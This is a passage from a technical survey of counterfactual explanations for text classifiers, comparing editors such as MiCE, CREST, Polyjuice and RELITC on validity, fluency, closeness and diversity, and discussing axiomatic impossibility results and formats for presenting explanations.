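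Other recent tests let the explained model write the edit. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a model alters a multiple-choice question and then solves its own version. This needs no human editor, but it leaves no independent answer to check against. If the model's solution differs from the answer the edit was meant to produce, either the edit or the solution may be wrong, as with the jelly-bean problem.

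### Wrong labels and traces of the editor

A small edit can change a text's true label, so testers can't always assume that the original label still applies. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* gives the example of changing "This movie is great" to "This movie is supposed to be great", which removes the praise. The researchers trained a second classifier on a small number of human-labelled pairs to label each edited text, given the original text and its label.

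Using a classifier to label edited texts worked well for training data. With human labels for only 10% of the edited texts, accuracy on edited texts improved about as much as with human labels for all of them. Using the classifier's labels in a test would be riskier, because if the classifier fails to account for "supposed to", an explained model with the same weakness will be scored as correct.

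Human labels are not always convincing either. In the researchers' sentiment data, "A dog is embraced by the dog" has the label "positive" and "A dog is not embraced by the dog" has the label "negative", but a careful reader might well call both neutral.

The results in Break, Perturb, Build allow an estimate of how much bad examples lower the scores. TASE scored 65.9 on the approved DROP questions and 57.3 on an unchecked sample with the same mix of alterations. Bad examples therefore account for roughly 9 of the 26 points that TASE lost on the unchecked sample compared with the original questions, and it still lost about 17 points on the approved ones.

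Wrong labels reduce consistency more, because a single one makes a correct model fail the whole set. Weighted by how often each alteration occurs, the validity rates for DROP imply that about 96% of the generated questions are valid. A set contains ten of them on average. If errors are independent and all sets have the average size, even a perfect model would be consistent on only about two thirds of the sets (0.96^10 ≈ 0.66).

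Language models can filter out bad edits, but they also remove many good ones. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two language models as judges on restaurant reviews that crowdworkers had edited to change the opinion of the food or the service. Other crowdworkers judged that 89 of the 529 edits had failed (the researchers had deliberately included many failures). Keeping only the edits that both models approved removed 84% of the failed edits and raised the share of correct ones from 83% to 94%. It also removed half of the correct edits, some for faults that the human labels did not cover. The correct edits that remain may be unusually clear, which would make the test easier.

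An editor can also produce unnatural text even when the label is correct. One question from Break, Perturb, Build reads "How many adult population does Cunter have?" A model that fails on it may be reacting to the grammar. In the fairness study, deleting words from a list turned one comment into a complaint that an article "didn't once mention "", "" or """. The researchers therefore discarded texts that were not fluent before they looked at toxicity scores.

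Models can also learn an editor's habits. When Geva and colleagues added generated questions to TASE's training data, its score on the generated DROP questions rose from 54.8 to 66.5. Its score on the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues wrote by hand for the same data rose only from 60.4 to 61.1. TASE had become better at this editor's questions, which a tester with only the generated set would have mistaken for better reasoning.

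A control edit would show how much the generator's style affects accuracy. The program could break a question into steps and rebuild it without changing them, which should produce the same question in the generator's wording. The answer would already be known, and any loss of accuracy would have to come from the wording or from mistakes in rebuilding the question.

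## Which properties can be met together

Suppose a classifier labels the review "The film was boring and the acting was wooden." as negative, and the word "Oscar" appeared mostly in favourable reviews in its training data. Here are three attempts to make the review positive.

| Edited text | Prediction | Words changed | Reads well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was exciting and the acting was wooden. | negative | 1 | yes |
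| The film was boring and the acting was Oscar. | positive | 1 | no |
| The film was exciting and the acting was superb. | positive | 2 | yes |

Each edit lacks one of the properties. The optimisation problem from the first section does not include fluency, so it would select the "Oscar" text. Adding a fluency requirement leaves fewer texts, so the smallest acceptable edit can only stay the same size or grow. This holds for every classifier and every added requirement. For "The film was boring.", the edit need not grow, because replacing "boring" with "exciting" is valid, small and fluent.

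Researchers often report conflicts between the scores for different properties. Some are unavoidable, but others arise because the editor missed a better text or because a score measures its property badly.

### Validity and the size of the edit

Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) argue in *CREST* that optimising directly for closeness can make counterfactuals less valid, less fluent and less diverse. They are criticising MiCE's binary search for the smallest share of the text to mask. Their editor, CREST, instead uses a rationaliser, a model that learns to predict the label from a limited selection of words. The user sets the limit, such as 30% of the text, and CREST masks the selected words. T5 fills the blanks, as it does in MiCE.

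The results below are for film reviews edited by MiCE with its search, by MiCE with a fixed share of the text masked, and, for comparison, by people.

| Editor | Validity (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | Distance (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 93.4% | 72.9 | 81.7 | 0.14 |
| MiCE with search | 72.1% | 76.7 | 73.8 | 0.20 |
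| MiCE, 30% masked | 76.8% | 79.4 | 49.6 | 0.39 |
| MiCE, 50% masked | 83.2% | 89.9 | 20.7 | 0.65 |
| CREST, 30% masked | 75.8% | 67.3 | 57.6 | 0.33 |
| CREST, 50% masked | 93.2% | 50.7 | 23.1 | 0.66 |

Validity and diversity both improve when MiCE stops searching for small edits, which supports the claim. Fluency doesn't support it, because MiCE's perplexity gets worse. The natural language inference data is a partial exception, where perplexity improves from 63.9 to 59.7 with 30% masked but worsens to 68.3 with 50%. CREST's perplexity improves with more masking on the film reviews and hardly changes on the inference data. These results don't establish a general conflict between closeness and fluency.

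Treviso and colleagues also write that CREST beats MiCE on every measure at a distance of about 0.40 on the natural language inference data. At that distance, CREST's counterfactuals are more valid (81.2% against 77.3%) and more diverse, but their perplexity is worse (62.6 against 59.7).

Treviso and colleagues measured a validity of 72.1% for MiCE, lower than the 100% flip rate that its inventors reported for film reviews. The inventors judged the edits with the model being explained, whereas Treviso and colleagues used a separate classifier. An edit just large enough to change the explained model's label may not change another model's, and it may be easy to undo, as MiCE's high inconsistency scores suggest. Part of the loss in validity therefore matters little for explaining the model, but it does matter when the edits are used as training data.

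The human edits are the best evidence that validity and closeness to the original text need not conflict. They had the smallest distance in the table and were as valid as the edits CREST made with half the text masked. Small valid edits therefore existed for most of these reviews, but the automatic editors often failed to find them. Further training on a few human edits also seemed to make CREST's edits more valid when little of the text could be masked, without making them less fluent.

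### Rankings in a shared benchmark

Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024) built the *CEval* benchmark because earlier researchers had used different data and measures and had compared their methods against different ones. It contains 488 film reviews, edited by crowdworkers and by the experts who wrote the contrast sets, and natural language inference examples edited only by crowdworkers. The explained model for each task is a BERT classifier.

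The methods tested were MiCE, CREST, Llama 2 with one example in its prompt, and GBDA, an adversarial attack that also penalises unnatural wording. GPT-3.5 rated grammar, cohesion and fluency from 1 to 5, and the last row averages the three. These are the results on film reviews.

| Measure | Better if | MiCE | GBDA | CREST | Llama 2 | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flip rate | higher | 100% | 97% | 71% | 70% | 81% | 85% |
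| rise in the target label's probability | higher | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| distance in tokens | lower | 38.5 | 46.1 | 70.5 | 73.9 | 29.3 | 25.0 |
| diversity in tokens | higher | 48.4 | 47.6 | 86.6 | 61.6 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| perplexity | lower | 62.1 | 84.1 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 56.2 | 52.4 |
| text quality | higher | 2.77 | 2.30 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.93 |

No editor leads on every measure. MiCE has the highest flip rate, GBDA raises the target's probability most, CREST is the most diverse, and Llama 2 has the best perplexity and text quality. People made the smallest edits. (Their diversity score is the distance between the expert's edit and the crowdworker's.)

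MiCE also made the smallest edits of the four automatic editors, so one editor can achieve both a high flip rate and a small distance. It has a higher flip rate than people partly because it has access to the classifier, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute the human failures partly to the classifier's errors. MiCE was the only editor that produced a noticeable number of texts with a target probability near one half, which explains why GBDA overtakes it in the second row.

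The ranking changes on the inference data. GBDA has the highest flip rate (94%), followed by MiCE (85%) and people (75%), with Llama 2 and CREST both at 39%. CREST makes the smallest edits, at 3.5 tokens, and Llama 2 again has the best perplexity and quality. Llama 2 and CREST have the same flip rate, but Llama 2 raised the target label's probability by 0.33 and CREST by only 0.10. Nguyen and colleagues take such a gap as a sign of edits near the decision boundary. But their flip rate counts any change of label, and this task has three labels, so some of CREST's edits may have produced a label other than the target.

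Three edited versions of one short review all changed its label, but the version with the fewest edits was less coherent. The review begins "If you haven't seen this, it's terrible. It is pure trash." and ends with the writer "still screwed up from it" after 17 years. MiCE changed two words, to "pretty" and "genius", but kept "screwed up", which doesn't fit the new praise. The expert changed three, to "incredible", "gold" and "pumped", so that the ending fits the rest. Llama 2's version, with "a masterpiece", "brilliance" and "in awe", takes five word edits.

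### Why perplexity rewards bland text

Perplexity depends on the average probability of the tokens, so it improves when an editor chooses common words or adds predictable ones. A text of four tokens, each with a probability of 1/10, has a perplexity of 10. Replacing one token with an apt but rare word of probability 1/1000 raises perplexity to about 32, if the other probabilities stay the same. Adding a stock phrase of four tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, then lowers it to about 8. The padded text scores better than the original, although the phrase may add nothing.

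This also puts small edits at a disadvantage. A favourable word in an otherwise hostile review is surprising, while an editor that rewrites the whole review can make every word fit. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, found this pattern on short film-review sentences. They also tested a second task, in which the classifier predicts whether a sentence answers a question, and sampled 1,000 inputs for each task.

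| Editor | Reviews: flip rate | Reviews: similarity | Reviews: perplexity | Questions: flip rate | Questions: similarity | Questions: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, direct | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

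HotFlip, an adversarial method, inserts whichever tokens the gradients favour, whereas CLOSS considers only replacements that are likely under a masked language model. FIZLE prompts GPT-4 Turbo for an edit, either directly or after asking it for the important words. Among Polyjuice and the two versions of FIZLE, the editor that preserved the least of the reviews produced the text with the lowest perplexity, which McAleese and Keane attribute to its freedom to rewrite.

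They conclude that methods with access to gradients gain validity but lose some plausibility, while language models do the reverse. The table supports this for CLOSS and FIZLE on the questions. It is not a general rule, because CLOSS beats HotFlip on all three measures on the questions, and FIZLE has a higher flip rate than HotFlip on the reviews.

Text with lower perplexity does not always seem more fluent to people. In the CREST study, two raters judged edits of 50 film reviews and two others judged edits of 50 inference examples. They found the human edits more natural than CREST's, although CREST's film reviews had a lower perplexity (50.7) than the human edits (72.9) and the original reviews (66.5). In CEval, CREST has the second-best perplexity on film reviews but the worst text quality as rated by GPT-3.5. Those ratings may be biased, since GPT-3.5 rated Llama 2's text above people's.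 Mistral 7B ranked the editors almost identically, but both models may be biased towards text written by language models.

### Automatic scores and human judges

The best test of the scores comes from a specialist subject. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) compares Polyjuice, PPLM and RELITC on sentences from the US Federal Reserve's policy committee. A classifier labels each sentence hawkish (favouring tighter monetary policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral. RELITC masks influential words and fills the blanks one by one to suit the target label.

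Native English speakers rated the fluency of edits to 100 sentences, with five ratings for each edit. Central bank employees rated fluency and plausibility for five of the sentences. A plausible edit had to fit both the subject and the target label.

| Measure | Better if | Polyjuice | PPLM | RELITC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| target label reached | higher | 34% | 51% | 74% |
| edit distance | lower | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
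| perplexity | lower | 91.0 | 37.0 | 100.9 |
| fluency, lay raters | higher | 3.40 | 2.86 | 3.43 |
| fluency, experts | higher | 3.45 | 2.26 | 3.90 |
| plausibility, experts | higher | 2.45 | 1.83 | 2.12 |

PPLM has by far the best perplexity, but both groups rated its text the least fluent. It generates a fixed number of tokens, so its sentences often break off. One ends with "during his first 100". Each word is predictable from those before it, so the missing end does not worsen the perplexity. PPLM generates text with GPT-2, which was also used to compute the perplexity. This could favour PPLM, but the three editors ranked in the same order when perplexity was computed with two other language models.

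For individual texts, the correlation between perplexity and rated fluency was −0.06 for lay raters and 0.12 for experts, neither distinguishable from zero. Edit distance correlated more strongly, at −0.21 and −0.56, so people tended to prefer smaller edits. No automatic measure had a clear correlation with plausibility, although five sentences are too few to rule one out.

Fluency and plausibility also conflicted. RELITC wrote the most fluent texts, but the experts complained that it misused technical terms, as in "the impact of the response is still robust". Polyjuice scored higher for plausibility, although it had not learned the vocabulary of central banking. The editors were probably too weak to achieve both. When Dobiczek and colleagues added an editor based on GPT-4o, it reached the target label for 22 of 25 sentences and the text seemed good, though its edits were about twice as large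 as RELITC's. Like Polyjuice, it had no information about the classifier, so the researchers doubt the value of its edits as explanations.

### A ceiling on diversity

One conflict follows from the definition of distance. Two texts that are both close to the original cannot be far from each other, since one can turn the first into the second by way of the original:

dist(c₁, c₂) ≤ dist(c₁, x) + dist(x, c₂).

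Averaging over all pairs in a set of texts gives

diversity ≤ 2 · (average distance from the original).

The four edits of "The film was boring." in the first section were 1.5 words from the original on average, so their diversity could not exceed twice that, or 3. It was 2.67. This limit applies to every editor that uses word-level Levenshtein distance.

Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between distance and diversity on film reviews. The six pairs of averages in the table give about 0.86, so they presumably calculated it differently. The limit still allows small edits to vary. Two one-word edits in different places reach it, and a reader may find them more different than two long paraphrases of the same idea.

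Diversity need not reduce text quality, either. When Nguyen and colleagues lowered Llama 2's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.2, diversity fell from 61.6 to 28.3 tokens, while text quality stayed at about 3.1.

### What filtering does to a comparison

Many counterfactual editors discard failed texts, which improves the average of the rest. Treviso and colleagues removed edits that CREST's own predictor did not assign to the target label. On the inference data with 30% masked, this raised validity from 75.5% to 96.4%, above the 93.9% of the unfiltered human edits. Validity rose because the inputs whose edits were discarded no longer counted, not because CREST had become better than people at writing counterfactuals.

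Filtering out failed edits also distorts the other measures when editors succeed on different inputs. An editor that changes only the easiest 40% of labels may appear to need very small edits, as with the self-generated counterfactuals about house prices. Filtering can also make edits look larger. CEval reports distances only for successful edits, and Llama 2's average was 73.9 tokens. A separate comparison of all its edits gives an average of 59.2, which implies that the 30% that failed changed only about 25 tokens on average. Llama 2 seems to have often failed because it changed too little.

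This calculation is only approximate. The same calculation with GBDA's corresponding figures (46.1 and 64.2) gives failed edits of about 650 tokens, so something else probably differs between the two comparisons.

In the financial study, counting only successful edits raises the average distance from 0.31 to 0.36 for Polyjuice and from 0.69 to 0.76 for PPLM, but lowers it from 0.14 to 0.12 for RELITC. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between RELITC and the other two widens.

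In a related effect, choosing the best of several attempts raises validity more for an editor with varied output. Dobiczek and colleagues generated five edits per sentence and kept the one with the highest score for the target label, which they consider fair because every editor had five attempts. But if each attempt succeeds independently 10% of the time, at least one of five succeeds in 41% of cases, whereas five identical attempts succeed in only 10%.

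A fairer comparison would count every input without a valid edit as a failure, then compare edit size and fluency on the inputs where all editors succeeded. Those inputs would be easier than average but the same for every editor.

### Trade-offs in tables of data

Guidotti tested more properties at once, on four data sets about income, credit and the risk of reoffending. He explained 100 predictions for each data set and classifier, and found no method that guaranteed every desired property. He describes the results as a showcase of existing methods, mostly run with default settings, so they do not prove that a better method is impossible.

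In one example, a neural network rejected a 24-year-old's loan application. Several explainers found that the network would approve the loan if the applicant had no telephone. This is a minimal change to a permitted feature, but few people would consider it a reason to grant a loan. The explainer DiCE returned more varied suggestions, but each changed at least five features, including the applicant's age.

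Guidotti found that explainers with more plausible counterfactuals tended to have less discriminative power, the ability to show what separates the classes. He measured plausibility as closeness to a real record. He measured discriminative power by giving a simple classifier only the original and its counterfactuals, then testing it on similar real records. These measures may account for part of the conflict. A counterfactual that barely differs from a realistic original is probably close to real records too, but it gives the classifier little to learn from.

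The explainer that best balanced these two properties copies feature values from real records, but it was also the least stable for similar inputs. Some explainers that appeared stable often returned no counterfactual for one of the two inputs being compared, so Guidotti warns that their stability scores are biased.

### Nine axioms and seven impossible combinations

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines nine axioms and proves that no explainer can satisfy certain combinations of them. The paper assumes a fixed, finite set of features, each with finitely many values. An explanation is a set of feature values, and an explainer returns zero or more explanations for each input.

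| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every input gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Inputs with the same prediction get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values of the input. |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values that all inputs with this prediction share. |
| Sceptical Validity | Changing all the explanation's values in the input, to whatever else, always changes the prediction. |
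| Novelty | An explanation contains no value of the input. |
| Strong Validity | No input that contains the explanation gets the original prediction. |
| Weak Validity | Putting the explanation's values into the input changes the prediction. |

A sentence with two slots is enough to show most of the conflicts between properties. The first slot holds "not" or stays empty, and the second holds "boring" or "exciting". A classifier that handles negation correctly labels "The film was boring." and "The film was not exciting." negative, and the other two sentences positive. All seven combinations of properties that cannot be met together include Success.

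| Combined with Success | Why it is impossible |
|---|---|
| Non-Triviality, Coreness | The two negative sentences share no slot value, so only an empty explanation remains. |
| Novelty, Strong Validity | For "The film was boring.", the new values are "not" and "exciting". Each of them also occurs in "not exciting", which is negative. |
| Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Feasibility | Both negative sentences need the same explanation but have no value in common. |
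| Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Novelty | The explanation must avoid the values of both negative sentences, which use up all four. |
| Non-Triviality, Feasibility, Novelty | The explanation must be part of the input and share nothing with it. |
| Feasibility, Weak Validity | Putting the input's own values into it changes nothing. |
| Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | If the only slot allows "boring", "dull" or "exciting", replacing "boring" may give "dull", which is still negative. |

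An explainer can avoid all these conflicts by returning nothing for some inputs. Amgoud and Cooper also prove that any combination of axioms can be satisfied by some explainer, unless it includes one of the seven conflicts or breaks a direct implication between axioms. For example, no explainer can satisfy Strong Validity without also satisfying Weak Validity, because the first implies the second.

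Certain sets of axioms define five families of explainer, which differ in the kind of reason they give. A necessary reason names values whose absence would change the prediction, and a sufficient reason names values whose presence would change it. Global reasons apply to a whole class, while local reasons apply to a single input. Local sufficient reasons can be sceptical, meaning they work in every input that contains them, or credulous, meaning they only have to work in the input being explained.

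| Family | Defining axioms | Explanations for "The film was boring." | Always exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| global necessary reasons | Coreness, Non-Triviality | none | no |
| local necessary reasons | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | "boring"; the empty first slot | no |
| global sufficient reasons | Strong Validity | "not" with "boring"; an empty first slot with "exciting" | yes |
| sceptical sufficient reasons | Novelty, Strong Validity | none | no |
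| credulous sufficient reasons | Novelty, Weak Validity | "not"; "exciting" | yes |

Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing explainers, including those that look for the closest input with another label, return credulous sufficient reasons. Counterfactual texts appear to be reasons of this kind. For example, replacing "boring" with "exciting" may change the label of one review, but "exciting" does not guarantee a positive label in other reviews.

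### Fixed slots and free text

The theorems apply directly when an editor may change only certain slots, as with LIME-LLM's masks or the four settings in the requests to a mobile network. They fit free text less well because an insertion moves the words that follow it. One could treat each position up to some maximum length as a feature, but adding "barely" before "boring" would then change two features instead of one, because "boring" would count as a new value in its new position. An insertion at the start of a long review could change almost every feature.

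Some of the existence results also fail in free text. With fixed slots, a complete sentence with a positive label is always a global sufficient reason, because every slot is already filled. In free text, the same sentence can appear inside a longer one, such as "Only my brother would claim that the film was exciting." Probably no phrase guarantees a positive label from an accurate classifier.

The conflict between Feasibility and Weak Validity does carry over, since an unchanged text keeps its label. It also remains true, as in the two-slot sentence, that a new word may change one text's label without changing every text's label.

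None of the nine axioms concerns closeness, fluency or diversity, so the theorems do not explain the trade-offs in the CREST and CEval results. Validity, closeness and a minimum level of fluency can be met together whenever at least one sufficiently fluent text receives the target label. The number of changed words is a whole number, so at least one of these texts must have the fewest changes. That text may still be far from the original, and no program can search every text to find it. However, a human edit that is valid, equally fluent and smaller than an automatic editor's proves that the editor could have done better.

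## What the finished counterfactual should look like

Suppose a user asks an editor for a version of "The film was boring." with the label "positive" and lets it change only the adjective. The editor returns "The film was exciting." on every run and edits similar reviews in the same way, so it is controllable and stable. Someone still has to decide what to show the reader. Wang and colleagues wrote that the two properties do not describe the format of a finished counterfactual, and they left that format open. At least six formats are possible.

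| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| full edited text | The film was exciting. |
| differences only | "boring" → "exciting" |
| conditional sentence | If the review had said "exciting" instead of "boring", the classifier would have labelled it positive. |
| words to delete | boring |
| varied set | The film was exciting. The film was not boring. The film kept me awake. |
| ranking of words | 1. boring, 2. film, 3. was |

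The first three forms differ mainly in convenience, because a reader who has the original review and knows the two labels can work out any of them from the others. For the remaining three, the program also has to check what happens when "boring" is missing, find further edits, or compare the influence of several words.

### The whole text or only the changes

Guidotti uses the term "counterfactual explanation" for both of the first two forms. He defines it as an instance x′ that receives a different decision from the original x and differs from it as little as possible. He then identifies the explanation with the changed values alone:

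δ(x, x′) = {x′ᵢ : x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ}.

In Guidotti's example, a bank refuses a loan to a customer who earns $12,000 a year and has other debts with the bank. A hypothetical, otherwise identical customer who earns $15,000 and has no such debts would get the loan. Guidotti calls this second customer the counterfactual example, and the explanation consists of the new income and the absence of debts.

The difference between the two definitions hardly matters for a loan application, because each value belongs to a named column. "Income: $15,000" makes sense without the rest of the record. In a text, the meaning of a changed word often depends on the words around it. In the earlier example from Gilo and Markovitch, the editor turned "never dull" into "never entertaining" to make a favourable sentence negative. A reader who saw only that "dull" had become "entertaining" would probably think the edit had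 turned criticism into praise.

Word-by-word differences can also split a phrase in misleading ways. A program comparing "The film was boring." with "The film kept me awake." can replace "was" with "kept" and "boring" with "me", then add "awake". With the same number of edits, it can add "kept", then replace "was" with "me" and "boring" with "awake". Neither list of edits sensibly explains the new label, so the program should present "was boring" → "kept me awake" as one change.

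Showing only the differences is easier to justify for long texts. When MiCE changed a rating from 7/10 to 4/10, a reader given both full reviews would have had to search for the one altered token. Highlighting the changes in the full edited text removes the need to search and keeps the context, so it seems the best default for anything up to a paragraph. For longer documents, the sentences around each change would usually be enough.

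### A conditional sentence

Gilo and Markovitch define a counterfactual explanation as a sentence saying that if the original text had been changed to the edited one, its classification would have changed from one label to another. They use "counterfactual example" and "counterfactual explanation" interchangeably because anyone can construct this sentence from the edited text.

The sentence still helps a reader who is new to the subject, because it names both labels and makes clear that they come from a classifier. "The movie was boring." with the label "positive" looks like the editor's mistake. Stating how the classifier would have labelled the review makes it easier to see that the mistake is the classifier's.

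A conditional sentence containing two full reviews would be unreadable, so in practice it would contain only the differences, as in the table. Readers of this shorter version can easily forget that the replacement is only a credulous sufficient reason in Amgoud and Cooper's sense, meaning that it may not work in other reviews.

The sentence also omits the classifier's confidence. Gilo and Markovitch accept an edited text only if the target label's probability exceeds a threshold the user can set, normally 0.5 in their experiments. The sentence reads the same whether the probability is 51% or 99%, although an edit that reaches only 51% is more likely to stop working after a small change to the text.

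### Words to delete

Martens and Provost's 2014 method for documents returns a set of words whose removal changes the label. The set must be irreducible, meaning that removing only part of it would not change the label. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) uses the same condition.

An irreducible set is not always the smallest one. Suppose a classifier labels "The film was boring, slow and badly acted" as negative. Removing "boring" changes the label, and so does removing "slow" and "badly" together, but removing only one of those two does not. Both {boring} and {slow, badly} are therefore irreducible, though the second is twice as large. To guarantee the smallest set, a program also has to compare sizes.

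A deletion set contains no new words, so the reader does not have to wonder whether a replacement reflects the classifier or the language model that generated it. It is also short, even for a long document. But it cannot include insertions, and the most natural way to make "The film was exciting." negative is to insert "not".

The meaning of the new label is also less clear. If a classifier with two labels classifies "The film was." as positive, this may only mean that nothing negative is left. Goethals and colleagues point out that Martens and Provost's method essentially treated a document as an unordered collection of words. Removing one word from such a collection still leaves an ordinary input. A modern language model processes words in order, so its output may change because the sentence is broken. Goethals and colleagues therefore replace words with underscores to show that something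 is missing, although a sentence with a blank is also unusual.

### A ranking of words

Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, use the counterfactual to help produce a list of important words. In the better of their two methods, a language model labels a review, writes a counterfactual and labels that too. If the label has changed, the model receives both texts and lists the k words in the original that mattered most for its first decision. Otherwise, it lists the words without a counterfactual.

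They also describe how to turn these lists into weights. The program repeats the procedure n times with some randomness, and each word's weight is the share of runs in which the list includes it. If "boring" appears in all ten runs and "film" in four, their weights are 1.0 and 0.4. Since every run selects k different words, the weights add up to k. A weight therefore measures how often the model selects a word, not how much the word changes the prediction.

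To test the lists, Tan and colleagues masked the k words and asked the same model to reverse the sentiment by filling the gaps. The decision-changing rate is the share of reviews whose label changed when the model classified the new text. The table compares direct prompting with the counterfactual method on 100 texts per data set.

| Texts and number of words | Llama 3 70B, direct | Llama 3 70B, counterfactual | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, counterfactual |
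|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, 1 word | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| film-review sentences, 1 word | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| film-review sentences, 2 words | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| full film reviews, 5 words | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

In the 16 comparisons, the counterfactual method scored higher in 11 and the same in 5, but the average gain was only about 0.02. The comparisons use the same reviews, so they are not independent. It is also unclear how much the choice of words to mask matters, because there was no baseline that masked random words. The Amazon reviews averaged about 11 words, and a model that can write a phrase in each of three gaps can probably reverse many of these reviews wherever the gaps are.

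A ranking omits the replacements and any effects that depend on two words together. Readers may also generalise from it too quickly. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, studied this with SHAP, a method that gives each word a number for its influence on the prediction. In one review the word "memorable" scored 0.48, on a scale from −1 to 1. Only 3.1% of words even more positive than "memorable" scored at least as high, though a reader would naturally expect all of them to. A range that held for about 90% of these words had to start at −0.01, which tells the reader almost nothing. These weights came from SHAP rather than from counterfactual texts, but a ranking based on a single review carries the same risk.

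### Whether the text has to be grammatical

Zhou and colleagues give four edited versions of "This restaurant is the best I have been, with especially great food." In their illustration, all four change the classifier's label.

| Edited text | Similar to the original | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| the original with "worst" and "terrible" | yes | yes |
| Rude service! | no | yes |
| the original with "resturant" | yes | no |
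| a string of random letters | no | no |

They argue that similarity and plausibility matter because both make an explanation easier to understand. A reader has to relate the edited text to the original, which is hard if the two have little in common or the edited text is strange.

Zhou and colleagues then give an exception to each requirement. A classifier trained on text without spelling mistakes may often fail on text that has them. Counterfactuals with typos would reveal this weakness, which correcting the spelling would hide. The typos should be random, because a typo selected for its effect may only show that one particular misspelling misleads the classifier. Readers also have to understand that the typos are deliberate.

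The other exception is a classifier that labels every sentence of at least ten words positive. Any valid counterfactual for a three-word sentence must be at least seven words longer, and so very different from the original. This is consistent with the usual definition, because the closest valid text is still the closest even when it is far away. But Zhou and colleagues add that sentences of more than ten words would help the reader grasp the phrase "at least", and a search for the smallest edit would never return those.

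Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "plausible". Gilo and Markovitch formally require the edited text to belong to the relevant domain, such as film reviews. Real reviews contain many typos, so "resturant" would meet this requirement. But their program's fluency check may reject an unusual spelling.

Guidotti describes a similar conflict for loan applications. Telling applicants that they would have succeeded if they had been younger is useless to them, but it may reveal an unfair system. Similarly, an ungrammatical text can be a poor explanation for the writer of a review but a valuable finding for the developer. A fluency filter makes sense when the reader wants to understand one ordinary prediction. When the aim is to find faults, I would show the texts that fail the filter separately, with a note on what is wrong with them.

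### One counterfactual or several

The main argument for a single counterfactual is that one edit takes less time to read than five. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) argue for several in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, a review that deals mainly with tabular data. To return only one, a program has to combine requirements such as closeness and plausibility into a single score, and the result depends heavily on how it combines them.

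They demonstrated this with two simple data sets and two requirements. The counterfactual had to be close to the input and lie where real examples of the target class were common. They tried optimizing a weighted sum of the two, optimizing each with the other as a constraint, and optimizing each alone. The counterfactuals were scattered over quite different parts of the data, although the input and the classifier were the same. Someone who sees only one of these counterfactuals cannot tell that another reasonable weighting would have produced a different explanation.

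The program also usually has no information about what the reader needs, so offering several counterfactuals lets readers choose the one that is useful to them. Laugel and colleagues cite teaching research in which medical students given a single analogy for a complex concept were at high risk of misunderstanding it. They also cite a direct test by Bove and colleagues, who found that several explanations improved people's understanding of a classifier and their satisfaction.

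A set of counterfactuals is useful only if its members differ in a relevant way. Laugel and colleagues distinguish three kinds of diversity, which might look like this for "The film was boring."

| What varies | Possible set |
|---|---|
| the requirement that each text meets best | the edit with the fewest changed words, and the most fluent one |
| the values in the edited text | "exciting", "funny" and "moving" in place of "boring" |
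| the action taken | replace the adjective, or insert "not" |

The diversity formula from the first section, which averages distance over pairs, fits the second row best. It would give "exciting", "thrilling" and "gripping" the same score as "exciting", "funny" and "moving", although the first three give the reader only one idea. Laugel and colleagues warn that many methods produce redundant explanations when a user asks for more of them. Two or three edits of different kinds are therefore probably better than ten of the same kind. An editor with control codes, such as Polyjuice, whose output Wu and colleagues describe as diverse sets of counterfactuals, can select for different kinds of edit directly.

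A set can also include edits that leave the label unchanged. Zhou and colleagues treated a group of related texts and their predictions as one explanation. They used Polyjuice to edit sentences from film reviews and compared the results with what they expected of a sentiment classifier.

| Edit | Expected prediction | As expected |
|---|---|---|
| replace a name | within 0.05 of the original probability | 91.4% |
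| insert a short, minor addition | within 0.05 of the original probability | 89.1% |
| negate the sentence | on the other side of 0.5 | 30.4% |
| negate a sentence of at most six words | on the other side of 0.5 | 56.2% |

The edited texts suggest that the result for negation reflects Polyjuice's editing errors rather than a serious weakness in the classifier. One review called a film the "dumbest, sketchiest movie on record" about a writer's coming-of-age. Polyjuice replaced "about" with "not", which left the insult intact, so there was no reason for the prediction to change. In another case it turned "Tailored to entertain!" into "No tails!", which is not a negation of the original. A reader who saw only the predictions would have blamed the classifier. Each edited text should therefore appear next to its prediction, and a success rate is only informative if the edits were what the user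 asked for.

### Distance in words or in meaning

Gilo and Markovitch let the user choose the distance that the editor minimises. It can be based on changed words, grammatical trees or sentence embeddings, which are meant to capture meaning. They argue that an editor that uses a trained language model may need resource-intensive retraining if the user wants texts with a similar meaning instead of texts that look similar. Their search only needs a different distance function.

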